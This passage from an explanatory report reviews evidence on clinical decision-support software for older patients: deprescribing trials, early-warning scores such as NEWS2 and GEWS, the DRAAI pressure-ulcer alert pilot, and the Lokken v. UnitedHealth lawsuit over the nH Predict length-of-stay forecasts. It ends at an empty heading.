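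| | SENATOR | OPERAM |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,537 | 2,008 |
| Who checked the advice first | Nobody | A doctor and a pharmacist |
| Advice carried out | About 15% | About 42%, two months later |
| Main outcome | Adverse drug reaction within 14 days | Drug-related hospital admission within 12 months |
| With the software | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Usual care | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| Ratio (95% confidence interval) | Odds ratio 0.98 (0.77–1.24) | Hazard ratio 0.95 (0.77–1.17) |

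The 42% is the average number of recommendations carried out per patient (1.16) divided by the average number made (2.75). It overstates the improvement on SENATOR because it excludes most of the software's signals, which the OPERAM team had already discarded. The software originally raised about six signals per patient, and 1.16 changes is about 19% of that. The team spared doctors a lot of bad advice, but the share of the software's signals that led to a prescription change was not much higher than in SENATOR.

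Deaths and falls did not differ significantly either. Quality of life in the software group was 2.3 points higher on a 100-point scale after a year. This was one of many secondary outcomes, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### Why neither trial found a benefit

Such results could occur because the advice was wrong, doctors ignored correct advice, or they followed correct advice and it did not help.

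There is good evidence that much of the advice was wrong, or at least unimportant. In *Computer-generated STOPP/START recommendations for hospitalised older adults* (Dalton, Curtin and colleagues, 2020), a pharmacist and a doctor reviewed the 925 recommendations that SENATOR's software made for 204 patients in Cork. They judged 61% to be of low or no relevance, or potentially harmful. The remaining 39% happens to match the share of signals accepted in OPERAM. The reviewers worked retrospectively from case records, so they may have missed things that the doctors on the ward knew.

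Doctors also ignored good advice. They carried out 15 of every 100 recommendations. If Cork was typical, experts would have judged 39 of every 100 relevant, so even if all 15 were among those, doctors left at least 24 relevant recommendations undone, more than half the total. Dalton and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to act on the more relevant advice, so better rules should raise uptake.

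An earlier trial suggests that uptake of the software's advice matters. In *Prevention of Adverse Drug Reactions in Hospitalised Older Patients* (2016), a pharmacist used software to review each patient's drugs. Adverse reactions occurred in 13.9% of these patients and 20.7% of the others, or one fewer affected patient for every 15 reviewed. The trial had about 740 patients, half as many as SENATOR. It is still the best evidence for having a person deliver the advice, though people also delivered it in OPERAM, which did not reduce admissions.

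Patients can also turn down good advice. *Hospital physicians’ and older patients’ agreement with individualised STOPP/START-based medication optimisation recommendations* (Huibers, Sallevelt and colleagues, 2022) reports on 371 recommendations that the OPERAM team discussed with 139 patients and their doctors at a Dutch hospital. Patient and doctor both agreed to 61% of them. The most common reason for rejecting one was that the patient did not want the change. Some patients had already tried to give up their stomach-acid tablets and failed. Others took sleeping tablets without feeling drowsy or falling, or said they were dependent on them. These are reasonable grounds for refusing, but a low uptake figure does not distinguish such refusals from reports that nobody read.

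It is much harder to show that patients followed the right advice and did not benefit. OPERAM appears to show it, since Blum and colleagues conclude that their programme reduced inappropriate prescribing without affecting admissions. Yet their own comparison of the two groups after two months found almost no difference in prescribing:

| Two months after enrolment | Software and team | Usual care |
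|---|---|---|
| At least one unnecessary drug | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| At least one missing drug | 70.1% | 71.4% |
| Average number of long-term drugs | 11.2 | 11.0 |

The claimed reduction is based on changes within the software group. Doctors in the other group presumably stopped some drugs too, and other doctors may have started new ones in both groups. The first two rows are crude measures, because a patient who stops one of three unnecessary drugs still counts as having one. But stopping a drug would lower the average number of drugs, and that didn't fall either. If prescribing was nearly the same in both groups, admissions would be expected to be nearly the same too, whether or not better prescribing prevents them.

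Blum and colleagues also looked separately at patients who had followed at least one recommendation to stop a drug. The hazard ratio for a drug-related admission in this group was 0.88, with an interval of 0.65 to 1.19. This result could reflect a useful benefit or none, and patients who agree to stop a drug may differ from those who don't.

The trial was probably too small to detect the effect it could realistically have had. Its designers planned to detect a 30% fall in drug-related admissions, but in the usual-care group only 100 of the 234 patients with such an admission had one that the assessors considered preventable. If carrying out 42% of the advice had prevented 42% of those, the total would have fallen by about 18%, a reduction well within the confidence interval. Even 18% is optimistic, because it assumes that the advice covered every preventable cause. Much of the advice concerned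 laxatives, vitamin D and antacids, which seldom affect whether someone goes to hospital. After two months, doctors had carried out only 19 of the 80 recommendations to start an ACE inhibitor, which can keep people with heart failure out of hospital.

A German-led trial in general practice comes closer to testing whether better prescribing helps patients, because those in the software group did end up on fewer drugs. The trial included 3,904 patients, according to Blum and colleagues. Hospital Healthcare Europe reports that after two years, 44.6% of the software group had died or had an unplanned hospital admission, compared with 48.4% under usual care. The difference was not statistically significant, but it would matter a great deal if it were real. The trial's organisers still recommended the software because, they argued, it cut prescribing without harming anyone. That is a fair argument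 for stopping drugs that patients don't need, but a proven benefit would be a stronger one.

### Which systems have improved care

The pattern of better processes without better health also appears in software for problems other than medication. *Effect of Interventions With a Clinical Decision Support System*, a 2021 systematic review by Damoiseaux-Volman, van der Velde and colleagues, examined 18 systems for older hospital patients, covering medication, delirium, falls and other problems. It counted 13 as effective, including six of the eight for medication review. Ten of the 13 were counted solely because they improved what staff did, such as prescribing fewer unsuitable drugs.

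| Patient outcome | Systems that measured it | Significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 10 | 0 |
| Falls | 6 | 2 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 5 | 0 |
| Adverse drug reactions or events | 2 | 1 |
| Discharge to the patient's own home | 2 | 1 |

The review covers articles found up to April 2020 and includes neither of the two large trials, SENATOR and OPERAM. Half of its 22 articles were before-and-after comparisons, which have the same weakness as Mount Sinai's delirium figures. Adding the two trials would make the software's record on patient outcomes worse.

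Three features were more common in the effective systems. Developers had studied the problem or current performance beforehand in nine of the 13 effective systems and none of the five ineffective ones. They had considered how staff worked in nine of the 13 and one of the five. Eight of the 13 combined the software with something else, usually staff training, as did one of the five. With only five ineffective systems, the last two differences could easily be chance, and the counts depend on what each article mentioned. The differences are consistent with SENATOR, which had no pilot study of the intervention and delivered a report without any additional support.

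### ADFICE_IT: advice with a fall-risk estimate

None of the 18 systems used a prediction model. ADFICE_IT, a Dutch system whose developers include several of the review's authors, has one. *Developing digital health interventions for falls prevention* (Groos, 2025) describes how it uses data from a patient's hospital record to estimate the chance of a fall in the next 12 months. The system then lists the patient's drugs that raise the risk, such as sedatives and some heart drugs, and advises how to reduce or stop each one. The doctor and patient can look at the results together, and the patient has a separate online portal.

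The team built the prediction model on data from 5,722 people aged 65 or over in three Dutch and German studies. The advice comes from more than 30 guidelines and from STOPPFall, a list of drugs that 24 European experts agreed on. The team checked every rule with test cases. Then a geriatrician from the team and an expert in geriatric pharmacy reviewed the advice for ten real patients, with a target of 90% agreement. This target is far higher than the 39% accepted in OPERAM, but ten patients are too few to show that the system meets it.

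NICE advises against using scores to predict falls, but ADFICE_IT uses its estimate to inform the conversation and perhaps to persuade a reluctant patient, not to decide who gets help. However, a woman who is told she has a 40% risk of falling still lacks the information she needs, which is how far that risk would drop if she gave up her sleeping tablets.

The system's effect on falls is still unknown. *Optimizing Medication Use and Reducing Falls in Older Adults* (Belimbegovski, Medlock and colleagues) describes a randomised trial in nine Dutch hospitals that is expected to include about 856 patients and runs until March 2027. The main outcome is the time to a first fall that causes injury. So far the team has reported interviews in which doctors found the system useful for preparing consultations, though some said it added to their paperwork. *Digital Health Interventions for Falls Prevention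 in Older People* (Delbaere, Ambrens and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in October 2026 that there were no trial results and advised clinics to wait for them. Because the trial compares the whole package with usual care, it won't show whether the risk estimate adds anything to the advice.

In *A randomized controlled trial to evaluate innovative decision support*, Westerbeek, Linn and colleagues (2025) tested a related system for general practice with seven family doctors and 84 patients. Patients who had the system took a larger part in decisions and felt less conflicted about them afterwards, and the consultations were no longer than usual. The effect on prescribing was unclear. Doctors changed the drugs of 23 of the 41 patients with the system and 18 of the 43 without it.

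One doctor in the comparison group had changed far more prescriptions than anyone else. When Westerbeek and colleagues left that doctor out, the system's effect became large and significant. They rightly called this finding inconclusive, because only two doctors remained in the comparison group and the researchers had chosen whom to drop after seeing the results.

### Prompts in the record system

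Simpler software has done better at changing prescriptions. *Electronic Health Record Intervention and Deprescribing for Older Adults* (Lauffenburger, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 201 American primary care doctors to usual care or to one of two kinds of prompt in the record system. The trial covered 1,146 patients with an average age of 74 who were taking potentially inappropriate drugs. One kind of prompt used precommitment, in which people commit in advance to a later action. The other used "boostering", which meant repeating the prompt.

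Doctors were 40% more likely to stop or reduce a drug with the precommitment version than under usual care, and 26% more likely with boostering. The Danish medical journal Ugeskriftet reports absolute increases of about 10 and 6.5 percentage points. These figures imply that doctors stopped or reduced a drug for about a quarter of patients under usual care and a little over a third with precommitment.

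The trial measured prescribing, not falls or admissions. Death rates were 1.4% with precommitment, 3.9% with boostering and 1.8% under usual care. If the groups were equal in size, these rates would correspond to about 5, 15 and 7 deaths. The higher rate with boostering deserves attention in later trials, but the numbers are small, and the group in which doctors stopped the most drugs had the fewest deaths.

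In a 2025 trial by McDonald, Estey and colleagues, software reports also led to more deprescribing in five Canadian care homes. According to the medical news site Consultant360, the trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have affected falls and other safety results, and nobody monitored whether staff followed the instructions for reducing doses gradually.

The next step is software that learns which prompts work on which doctors. The registry entry *Using Reinforcement Learning to Personalize Electronic Health Record Tools to Facilitate Deprescribing* lists a trial of this approach with 1,249 participants, completed in March 2026, but gives no results. Persuading doctors more effectively is an improvement only if the advice is right. If doctors had followed all of SENATOR's recommendations, they would have carried out the potentially harmful ones too.

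Language models might improve the advice itself. Delbaere and colleagues describe research that uses them to find early signs of falls in clinical notes, and they could similarly find the old letter that explains why a patient takes omeprazole. At the Dutch hospital in OPERAM, 41% of the rejected recommendations for osteoporosis drugs were rejected because new information from the discussion made them unnecessary. A model could have caught some of these if the information was in the notes. It would have made less difference to the 22 rejected recommendations to stop sleeping tablets or similar sedatives, because in 20 of those cases the patient didn't want to stop.

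## Deterioration and pressure-ulcer alerts for nurses and care-home staff

A new infection in an older patient may need attention the same day, and a nurse or carer is usually the first to notice it. Hospitals in England use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to help these staff decide when to call for help. The score dates from 2012, and the current version, NEWS2, from 2017. Staff take the readings, and in some hospitals the record system adds up the points.

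### How NEWS2 works

The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 1* (2017) gives these points:

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | Up to 8, or 25 and over |
| Oxygen in the blood | 96% and over | 94–95% | 92–93% | Up to 91% |
| Receiving extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | Up to 90, or 220 and over |
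| Pulse | 51–90 | 41–50, or 91–110 | 111–130 | Up to 40, or 131 and over |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused or not fully awake |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, or 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 and over | Up to 35.0 |

The total determines who should see the patient and how soon. The Royal College of Physicians recommends that a registered nurse assess anyone with a total of 1 to 4. At 5 or 6, a ward doctor or a nurse from the acute team should review the patient urgently, and at 7 or more, a team with critical-care skills should make an emergency assessment. A patient who scores 3 on any single measure also needs an urgent review. Staff repeat the readings at least every 12 hours for a total of 0, every four to six hours for 1 to 4, and hourly for 5 or more or a 3 on any single measure.

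The college credits NEWS with a "step-change improvement in safety and clinical outcomes". But Hodgson, Greaves and colleagues (2021) note in *A study to introduce National Early Warning Scores (NEWS) in care homes* that researchers have struggled to show that early warning scores reduce illness or deaths.

### One frail patient, two kinds of error

A hypothetical patient shows how NEWS2 can give a score that is too high or too low. She is 86 and has dementia and severe lung disease, for which she uses oxygen all day. Blood tests have shown that her lungs don't clear carbon dioxide properly. NEWS2 has a second oxygen scale for such patients, on which a saturation of 88% to 92% is normal, but a clinician has to decide to use it. Under NEWS2, staff should also treat confusion as new unless they know otherwise.

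| | Usual day | Points if staff don't know her | Points if they do | With an infection | Points if they know her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Oxygen in the blood | 91% | 3 | 0 | 91% | 0 |
| Extra oxygen | Yes | 2 | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 150 | 0 | 0 | 116 | 0 |
| Pulse | 72 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 0 |
| Consciousness | Unsure of the date | 3 | 0 | Unsure of the date | 0 |
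| Temperature (°C) | 36.3 | 0 | 0 | 37.7 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **8** | **2** | | **2** |

On an ordinary day, staff who don't know the patient would call the critical-care team. Staff who know her would rightly not call, but they would see no change in her score when she became ill. Her temperature would have risen by 1.4°C and her blood pressure would have fallen by 34 mmHg, but every reading would still be in the normal range.

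A weak fever response like hers is fairly common. *Geriatric Fever Score* reports that 20% to 30% of older people who arrive at emergency departments with an infection have a blunted fever. It cites a consensus that a temperature of 37.2°C in the ear, or a rise of 1.3°C above the person's usual level, should count as fever. The average effect of age is small. In *Is age associated with different vital signs in adults presenting to hospital*, a meta-analysis of hospital patients with bacterial infections, older adults were 11% less likely to have a fever and only 0.14°C cooler. A normal temperature is therefore weak evidence against infection in an older person, but most older people with a serious infection still get a fever.

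Frailty seems to matter more. In patients hospitalised with COVID-19, NEWS2 had a sensitivity for poor outcomes of 86% in people without frailty and 61% in frail people, according to *Impact of frailty on the performance of the National Early Warning Score*. *One Score Fits All?* cites a study in which NEWS2 had an AUROC for death within 30 days of 0.70 in frail people over 75 and 0.88 in younger patients. Part of that gap may be unrelated to vital signs, because a frail person can survive the acute illness and still die within 30 days.

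### What fewer alarms cost

Geriatricians in Belgium designed a version for frail patients, the Geriatric Early Warning Score (GEWS). It gives no points for an oxygen level of 91% or more, but it adds points once temperature reaches 37.2°C, pulse reaches 76 or blood pressure falls below 120. It also adds points for pain, agitation and the amount of oxygen the patient needs. If the invented patient uses one litre of oxygen a minute, her GEWS rises from 1 on a usual day to 5 with the infection.

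In *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025) compared GEWS with the original NEWS in 511 patients at three Belgian hospitals. The patients had a median age of 85 and a median Clinical Frailty Scale level of 6. The researchers calculated both scores afterwards from the records, so neither affected care. They counted a deterioration when a patient died unexpectedly, moved to intensive care or a similar unit, switched to palliative care after an unexpected event, or needed urgent treatment such as antibiotics, fluids or surgery. There were 348 deteriorations. For predicting deterioration within 12 hours, GEWS had an AUROC of 0.80 and NEWS 0.73.

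The table converts the published alert rates to a 24-bed ward. A true warning is an alert in the 12 hours before a deterioration.

| Rule for an alert | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts per day | Alerts per true warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS of 5, or 3 on one measure | 35.7% | 93.4% | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| GEWS of 4, or 3 on one measure | 51.9% | 90.3% | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| GEWS of 5, or 3 on one measure | 39.7% | 94.8% | 3.6 | 3.1 |
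| NEWS of 5 only | 30.3% | 96.7% | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| GEWS of 5 only | 36.2% | 97.7% | 2.1 | 2.0 |

These low sensitivities are calculated per set of readings, not per patient. The published figures imply about 630 sets of readings before the 348 deteriorations, so the score could miss a patient in the morning and still trigger an alert for the same patient in the afternoon.

The researchers had planned to trigger an alert at a GEWS of 4, or a score of 3 on any one measure. This rule produced so many alerts that they feared staff would stop responding, so they now recommend alerting only at a GEWS of 5. The change would cut alerts on the ward from six a day to two, but it would also cut true warnings from about 1.5 a day to 1.1 and raise the share of missed readings from 48% to 64%.

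The two parts of this change are not equally worthwhile. About 15% of readings with a GEWS of exactly 4 and no measure scoring 3 came before a deterioration, compared with only about 7% of readings with one measure scoring 3 and a total below 5. By the threshold rule, a team willing to review anyone with a 10% risk should therefore keep responding to a total of 4 but could drop the single-measure alert.

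To try to recover some of the lost warnings, Baeyens and colleagues advise nurses to recheck a patient with a GEWS of 4 within two hours, to repeat all the readings after any single score of 3, and to act on a strong gut feeling whatever the GEWS. This is sensible, but the rechecks take up nurses' time and aren't included in the count of alerts.

The advantage of GEWS over NEWS is also less certain than the AUROCs suggest. Urgent treatments made up 91% of the deteriorations, and geriatricians decided when to give them. If a geriatrician prescribes antibiotics to a patient with a temperature of 37.6°C, the study counts a deterioration, and GEWS's measured accuracy rises because it gives points for that temperature. Geriatricians at one of the three hospitals had designed GEWS, so the score may partly reflect how they treat patients. For the 31 deaths, transfers and moves to palliative care,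 GEWS was not significantly better than NEWS (AUROC 0.85 against 0.81), but 31 events are too few to rule out a real difference.

At the higher threshold, used for calling critical-care staff, a GEWS of 8 produced 0.5 alarms per 100 patient-days and a NEWS of 7 produced 1.3. But GEWS gave 40% fewer true warnings of these life-threatening events. This reduction did not meet the study's strict standard of significance, but that does not justify assuming that GEWS is safe.

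Baeyens and colleagues did not test GEWS against NEWS2. The lack of a comparison may matter little for patients with chronic lung disease. In *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*, NEWS2 predicted death within 24 hours slightly less well than NEWS (0.860 against 0.881) among 48,898 admissions of patients at risk of the type of respiratory failure associated with that disease. The lack of a comparison matters more for delirium, because NEWS2 gives 3 points for any new confusion, while GEWS gives them for agitation. A patient with delirium who is quiet but awake could therefore score 0 for consciousness on GEWS.

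### Readings in care homes

English care homes have taken up NEWS2 too, often as part of a paper form called RESTORE2. Staff first look for "soft signs", such as a poor appetite or worse skin colour, then take readings for NEWS2, and finally follow a script for telling a doctor or ambulance service what is wrong. Most care homes in the UK are residential homes, which have no nurses of their own, so care staff would have to do all of this.

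No study has established how accurate NEWS2 is when care-home staff use it. *Recognition and management of acute functional decline in older people* describes NEWS2's performance in care homes as unclear, and cites a Norwegian study in which repeating the readings as recommended was not feasible. The Royal College of General Practitioners declined in 2020 to endorse routine use of NEWS2 in primary care, partly because nobody had validated it there.

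*Which acute deterioration tools are used in long-term care facilities* (Barker, Eastaugh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies. None compared a tool with ordinary care or measured residents' experience. The only randomised study, a pilot of two other tools in 14 nursing homes, failed because staff hardly used them. Over ten months, staff filled in 16 forms reporting a change in a resident.

Care homes have had similar trouble with RESTORE2. Nwolise, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of RESTORE2 in Care Homes in England*, interviewed 15 staff and surveyed 20 more. Only two people in each group worked in a home that used the whole tool. One senior carer described struggling to find a resident's pulse. A manager said that some family doctors wanted carers to take readings, while others promised to send district nurses, who then didn't turn up. Managers of residential homes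 also worried about liability if a carer made a mistake.

The evidence on whether RESTORE2 reduces hospital transfers is mixed. Some of the staff Nwolise and colleagues interviewed thought it had reduced emergency calls and admissions, while others saw no change. In the survey, 10 of 15 respondents agreed that it *could* reduce unnecessary transfers. Earlier reports of fewer admissions, summarised by NIHR ARC Greater Manchester in 2020, were also qualitative and seem to have come from 17 homes.

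The most impressive figures come from Health Call, an app in which care staff enter readings and a description of the problem. The app calculates NEWS2, and a clinician with access to the resident's health record replies with advice during working hours. Garner, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of digital technology in care homes*, analysed data on 8,702 residents of 118 homes in north-east England. Residents registered on the app had 11% fewer emergency attendances and 25% fewer emergency admissions than residents not yet registered.

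There are reasons to doubt that the app alone achieved this. Homes adopted it without randomisation, at different times between 2018 and 2021, and the pandemic began during that period. The researchers followed each resident from the first record that placed them in the home, which was sometimes a hospital discharge. People who have just left hospital are more likely to go back, so starting there could have made the period before registration look worse.

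Some of the modelling results are also implausible. Garner and colleagues report that hospital stays became 28% shorter with every month of the study, on top of an initial drop. At that rate, the average stay would shrink by 98% within a year. Even if the fall in admissions is real, the clinician's advice may have contributed more to it than the score did.

Gayot, Laubarie-Mouret and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility and Integration of a Clinical Decision Support System*, tried more ambitious software in two French nursing homes. Residents and nurses answered its questions about symptoms, and it rated the urgency. The INTEL@MED-FAISA study covered 18 medical events, each requiring an average of 15 minutes' data entry, and shows only that nurses can use such a tool.

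### When the score and the carer disagree

Care staff often worry about a resident whose score is low. Barker and colleagues' care-home review summarises an earlier study of 19,604 NEWS readings from 46 English homes:

| NEWS total | Routine readings | Readings taken because staff were worried |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 76% | 62% |
| 3–4 | 18% | 21% |
| 5 or more | 7% | 17% |

High scores were more than twice as common when staff were worried. But 83% of the readings taken when staff were worried were below 5, the threshold for an urgent response unless a single measure scores 3. The study can't show how many of these residents were ill. If even a small share were, a home that called for help only at a score of 5 or more would miss many ill residents.

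In the four homes Hodgson and colleagues studied, staff used their own observations as well as the score. They took 356 extra readings after falls, vomiting or other signs of illness, and about two-thirds led to a referral, usually to the resident's family doctor. Thirty-one led to a hospital admission. Admissions were more common at higher scores, but the doctors could have been responding to the score itself.

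Staff there valued NEWS as "proof" that doctors and paramedics would believe, but said that knowing the resident mattered more. The manager of one home told staff who were still worried when the score hadn't changed, "if you're going with your gut, you go with your gut". One carer compared each score with the resident's usual one and repeated the readings an hour later if someone who normally scored 1 had reached 3. This comparison is a good way to allow for long-standing abnormalities, but it would not have helped the invented woman with the infection, whose score stayed at 2.

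Royal College of Physicians guidance states that concern about a patient should always override NEWS if a professional thinks more care is needed. It is harder for an unlicensed carer to insist on this when a doctor on the phone asks for the score and it is low, such as 2.

A low score can also lead staff to wait. Care-home staff interviewed for *Feasibility of a placebo-controlled trial of antibiotics for possible urinary tract infection* said that NEWS2 and RESTORE2 gave them confidence to "watch and wait". A nurse told Nwolise and colleagues that a raised temperature or confusion used to mean an emergency call, but that the decision now depended on the score. Waiting may spare residents an exhausting and pointless trip to hospital. It could also be a sign of automation bias, and the interviews did not measure how many residents got worse while staff waited. A safer rule would treat a high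 score as an additional reason to call for help, but never use a low score to dismiss a carer's concern.

### Pressure-ulcer alerts in Rotterdam

Pressure ulcers are wounds that form where body weight presses on the skin for too long. They develop more slowly than sepsis, so staff have more time to prevent them by turning the patient, checking the skin and changing the mattress. Nurses have traditionally judged the risk with forms such as the 11-item Waterlow score. At Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, nurses had to fill it in twice a week until May 2023.

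The hospital's own software, DRAAI, calculates each patient's pressure-ulcer risk every day from age, mobility, medicines, blood results and other facts in the record. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts* (Spoon, de Vroed and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.82 for DRAAI, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for Waterlow. DRAAI would save nurses the paperwork even if it were no more accurate than Waterlow.

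DRAAI was tested on three wards in the summer of 2023 and flagged 128 of 428 admissions. Nurses looked at the list of flagged patients together at the morning meeting and were supposed to write a prevention plan for each one.

| Prevention plan | Flagged admissions |
|---|---|
| Written before the first alert | 29 |
| Within 24 hours of it | 40 |
| 24 to 48 hours after it | 14 |
| Later | 18 |
| Never | 27 |

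Spoon and colleagues report that nurses followed up 101 of 128 alerts (nearly 80%). But 29 of the plans counted as follow-up already existed, so only 72 were written after an alert (56% of alerts). Nurses would probably have written some of these anyway, since they also wrote plans for 43 of the 300 patients DRAAI never flagged. Those 43 plans are reassuring because they show that nurses had not left the judgement entirely to the software.

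During the pilot, the team discovered that DRAAI was giving a green tick to some plans that contained no preventive measures. The team changed the software so that only plans with at least one measure received a tick.

Of the 55 nurses who answered a questionnaire, 16 thought DRAAI rated the risk higher than they would, and 16 thought it rated the risk lower (five said both). Among those who had used it, 35 of 40 agreed that it helped them assess risk, but 38% of respondents were neutral about trusting it. One nurse was annoyed that the warning mark stayed on the screen after she had disagreed with it. Some nurses had thought a prediction meant that the patient already had an ulcer.

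When nurses disputed an alert, a member of the project team explained the patient's risk factors, and most of the nurses then agreed with DRAAI. They may have learned from the explanation or deferred to the people who built the tool. After nurses complained, the team lowered the threshold slightly, added predictors such as oxygen therapy, and listed patients who already had an ulcer separately. These changes were probably improvements, but the published AUROC applies to an earlier version.

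The pilot did not measure whether fewer patients developed pressure ulcers. A comparison with earlier years would not show whether DRAAI had reduced them, because the hospital had introduced pressure-reducing mattresses in May 2023, just before the pilot began. A false alarm from DRAAI does little harm to the patient, so flagging 30% of admissions may be reasonable if the wards have enough staff to act on the alerts.

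Some of the nurses wanted similar predictions for other problems they are responsible for preventing. Each new tool would add to the same morning list. A 24-bed ward with DRAAI's flag rate would have about seven patients marked for pressure ulcers. The Graz delirium tool, which flagged 35% of surgical patients, would mark about eight for delirium, and GEWS would add two alerts a day. Studies that test one tool at a time can't show how many alerts a nurse would act on when several tools are in use.

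## The nH Predict length-of-stay forecast and denied nursing care

nH Predict is software that forecasts how long an older person will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. A false alarm on a hospital ward usually brings a patient some unnecessary attention, but a patient can lose care when an insurer acts on a wrong forecast. The software's maker, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, whose insurance arm is the largest provider of private Medicare plans in the United States. Patients and their families are suing the group, alleging that the forecasts determined when it stopped paying for care.

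### Private Medicare plans and care after hospital

Medicare lets older Americans get their public insurance benefits through a private plan. In 2023 these Medicare Advantage plans had 30.8 million members, just over half of everyone eligible, according to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). Each plan submits a yearly bid with its expected monthly cost per member, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, must approve the rates. A plan then generally keeps more of its income if members use less care.

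Congress intended the plans to control costs, and a patient who could recover just as well at home gains little from a longer stay. But the arrangement also gives insurers a financial reason to end stays too early.

Post-acute care is the nursing and therapy people receive after a serious illness or injury, usually following a hospital stay. They may get it in a skilled nursing facility, a rehabilitation hospital, a long-term acute care hospital or at home. Medicare pays for a skilled nursing facility only while the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can't practically get it elsewhere. Someone who needs physiotherapy only twice a week no longer qualifies. The insurer therefore has to decide during the stay, often more than once, whether to keep paying.

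### What the software forecasts

Allysia Druga, a vice president at naviHealth, described nH Predict in a sworn statement that accompanied UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The software uses data on past patients to estimate a new patient's length of stay, intensity of therapy, physical improvement, need for help after discharge and risk of returning to hospital. It also shows where similar patients went next. Its data come only from stays in skilled nursing facilities.

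Care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, use the forecast to plan the patient's discharge, for example by ordering safety equipment for the home. They also use it to help choose when to review whether the stay still qualifies for coverage. A coordinator can extend coverage but can't end it. If the coordinator can't establish that the stay still qualifies, a physician decides. About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 physicians for all its reviews.

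Even on the company's account, the forecast affects when coverage is reviewed. A forecast that was too short could lead to earlier reviews, and more of them, even if no physician ever saw it. If each review had a 5% chance of wrongly ending a patient's care, four reviews would raise the chance to about 19%.

From 2019 until May 2023, naviHealth's reviewers also ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing-facility admission to a physician. UnitedHealth Group says the physicians never relied on nH Predict to refuse care. But if they saw the reports, a short forecast could have influenced their decisions without being cited.

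The inputs are less certain. The plaintiffs, relying on reporting by the medical news site STAT, list diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, which they say the software compares with a database of six million patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the whole paragraph containing this list and does not offer another. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), the plaintiffs call the inputs "surface-level patient demographic information", but their own list includes diagnosis and physical function, which are not demographic.

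Druga gives no figure for the accuracy of the forecasts. A useful figure would be the typical gap, in days, between the forecast and the stay the patient needed, measured on patients outside the database. Comparing forecasts with actual stays would overstate the software's accuracy, because the insurer helps determine when a stay ends. If the insurer stops paying on day 17 and the patient goes home, a 17-day forecast looks perfect. If naviHealth then adds that stay to its data, later forecasts will be based partly on the shortened stay, as if it were a normal one.

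### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the complaint, he could not begin physiotherapy until a doctor removed his splint in late June. UnitedHealth paid for his care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, saying that more days in the facility were "not medically necessary". His physiotherapist was still recording weakness and reduced movement. His appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023.

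The estates of Lokken and another member, Dale Tetzloff, filed the case in November 2023 as a proposed class action on behalf of everyone the company had treated in the same way. More patients and families joined in an amended complaint in April 2024. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians and disciplined employees who departed from its forecasts. A company spokesman quoted by Brown (2023) said that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide to the care a patient may need. In a separate suit over the same software, Humana's *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) similarly states that physicians made every denial individually.

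In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota decided which claims could proceed. At that stage he had to assume that the allegations were true. Patients normally have to complete a four-level appeals process before they can sue over Medicare benefits, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. The court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) waived the requirement because the plaintiffs had allegedly suffered irreparable harm and the company had allegedly made the process futile. The plaintiffs accused the company of issuing a new denial after each successful appeal and of paying the few claims that got near the final level, so that no case reached a court.

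Tunheim then dismissed five of the seven claims, including those for unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith. Federal Medicare law overrides state law on how these insurers decide coverage, and the dismissed claims would have required the court to rule on matters that federal rules already govern, such as whether using nH Predict to deny care was reasonable. The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. They are based on documents in which the company told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions.

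The surviving case is therefore about who made the decisions. The company could lose if physicians simply approved what the software suggested and win if they truly decided each patient's case, however accurate the forecasts were.

The two sides have since fought mainly over documents. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over records on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and how the company's AI review board oversaw it (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The order also covers records on the discipline and pay of care coordinators. But the company can withhold the software's data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it, so the plaintiffs may find it hard to test the forecasts.

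By August 2026, neither side had questioned any witnesses under oath about the facts. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that members paid for a human review they did not receive. On 1 September, Elkins allowed the company to add the defence that courts can't reopen rates a regulator has approved, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). She also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. As of September, the court had not certified a class or ruled on whether nH Predict replaced physicians. Elkins (2026), in *Scheduling Order*, had earlier set a trial-ready date of December 2027, but the parties were due to propose new deadlines.

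### The Senate's figures on denials

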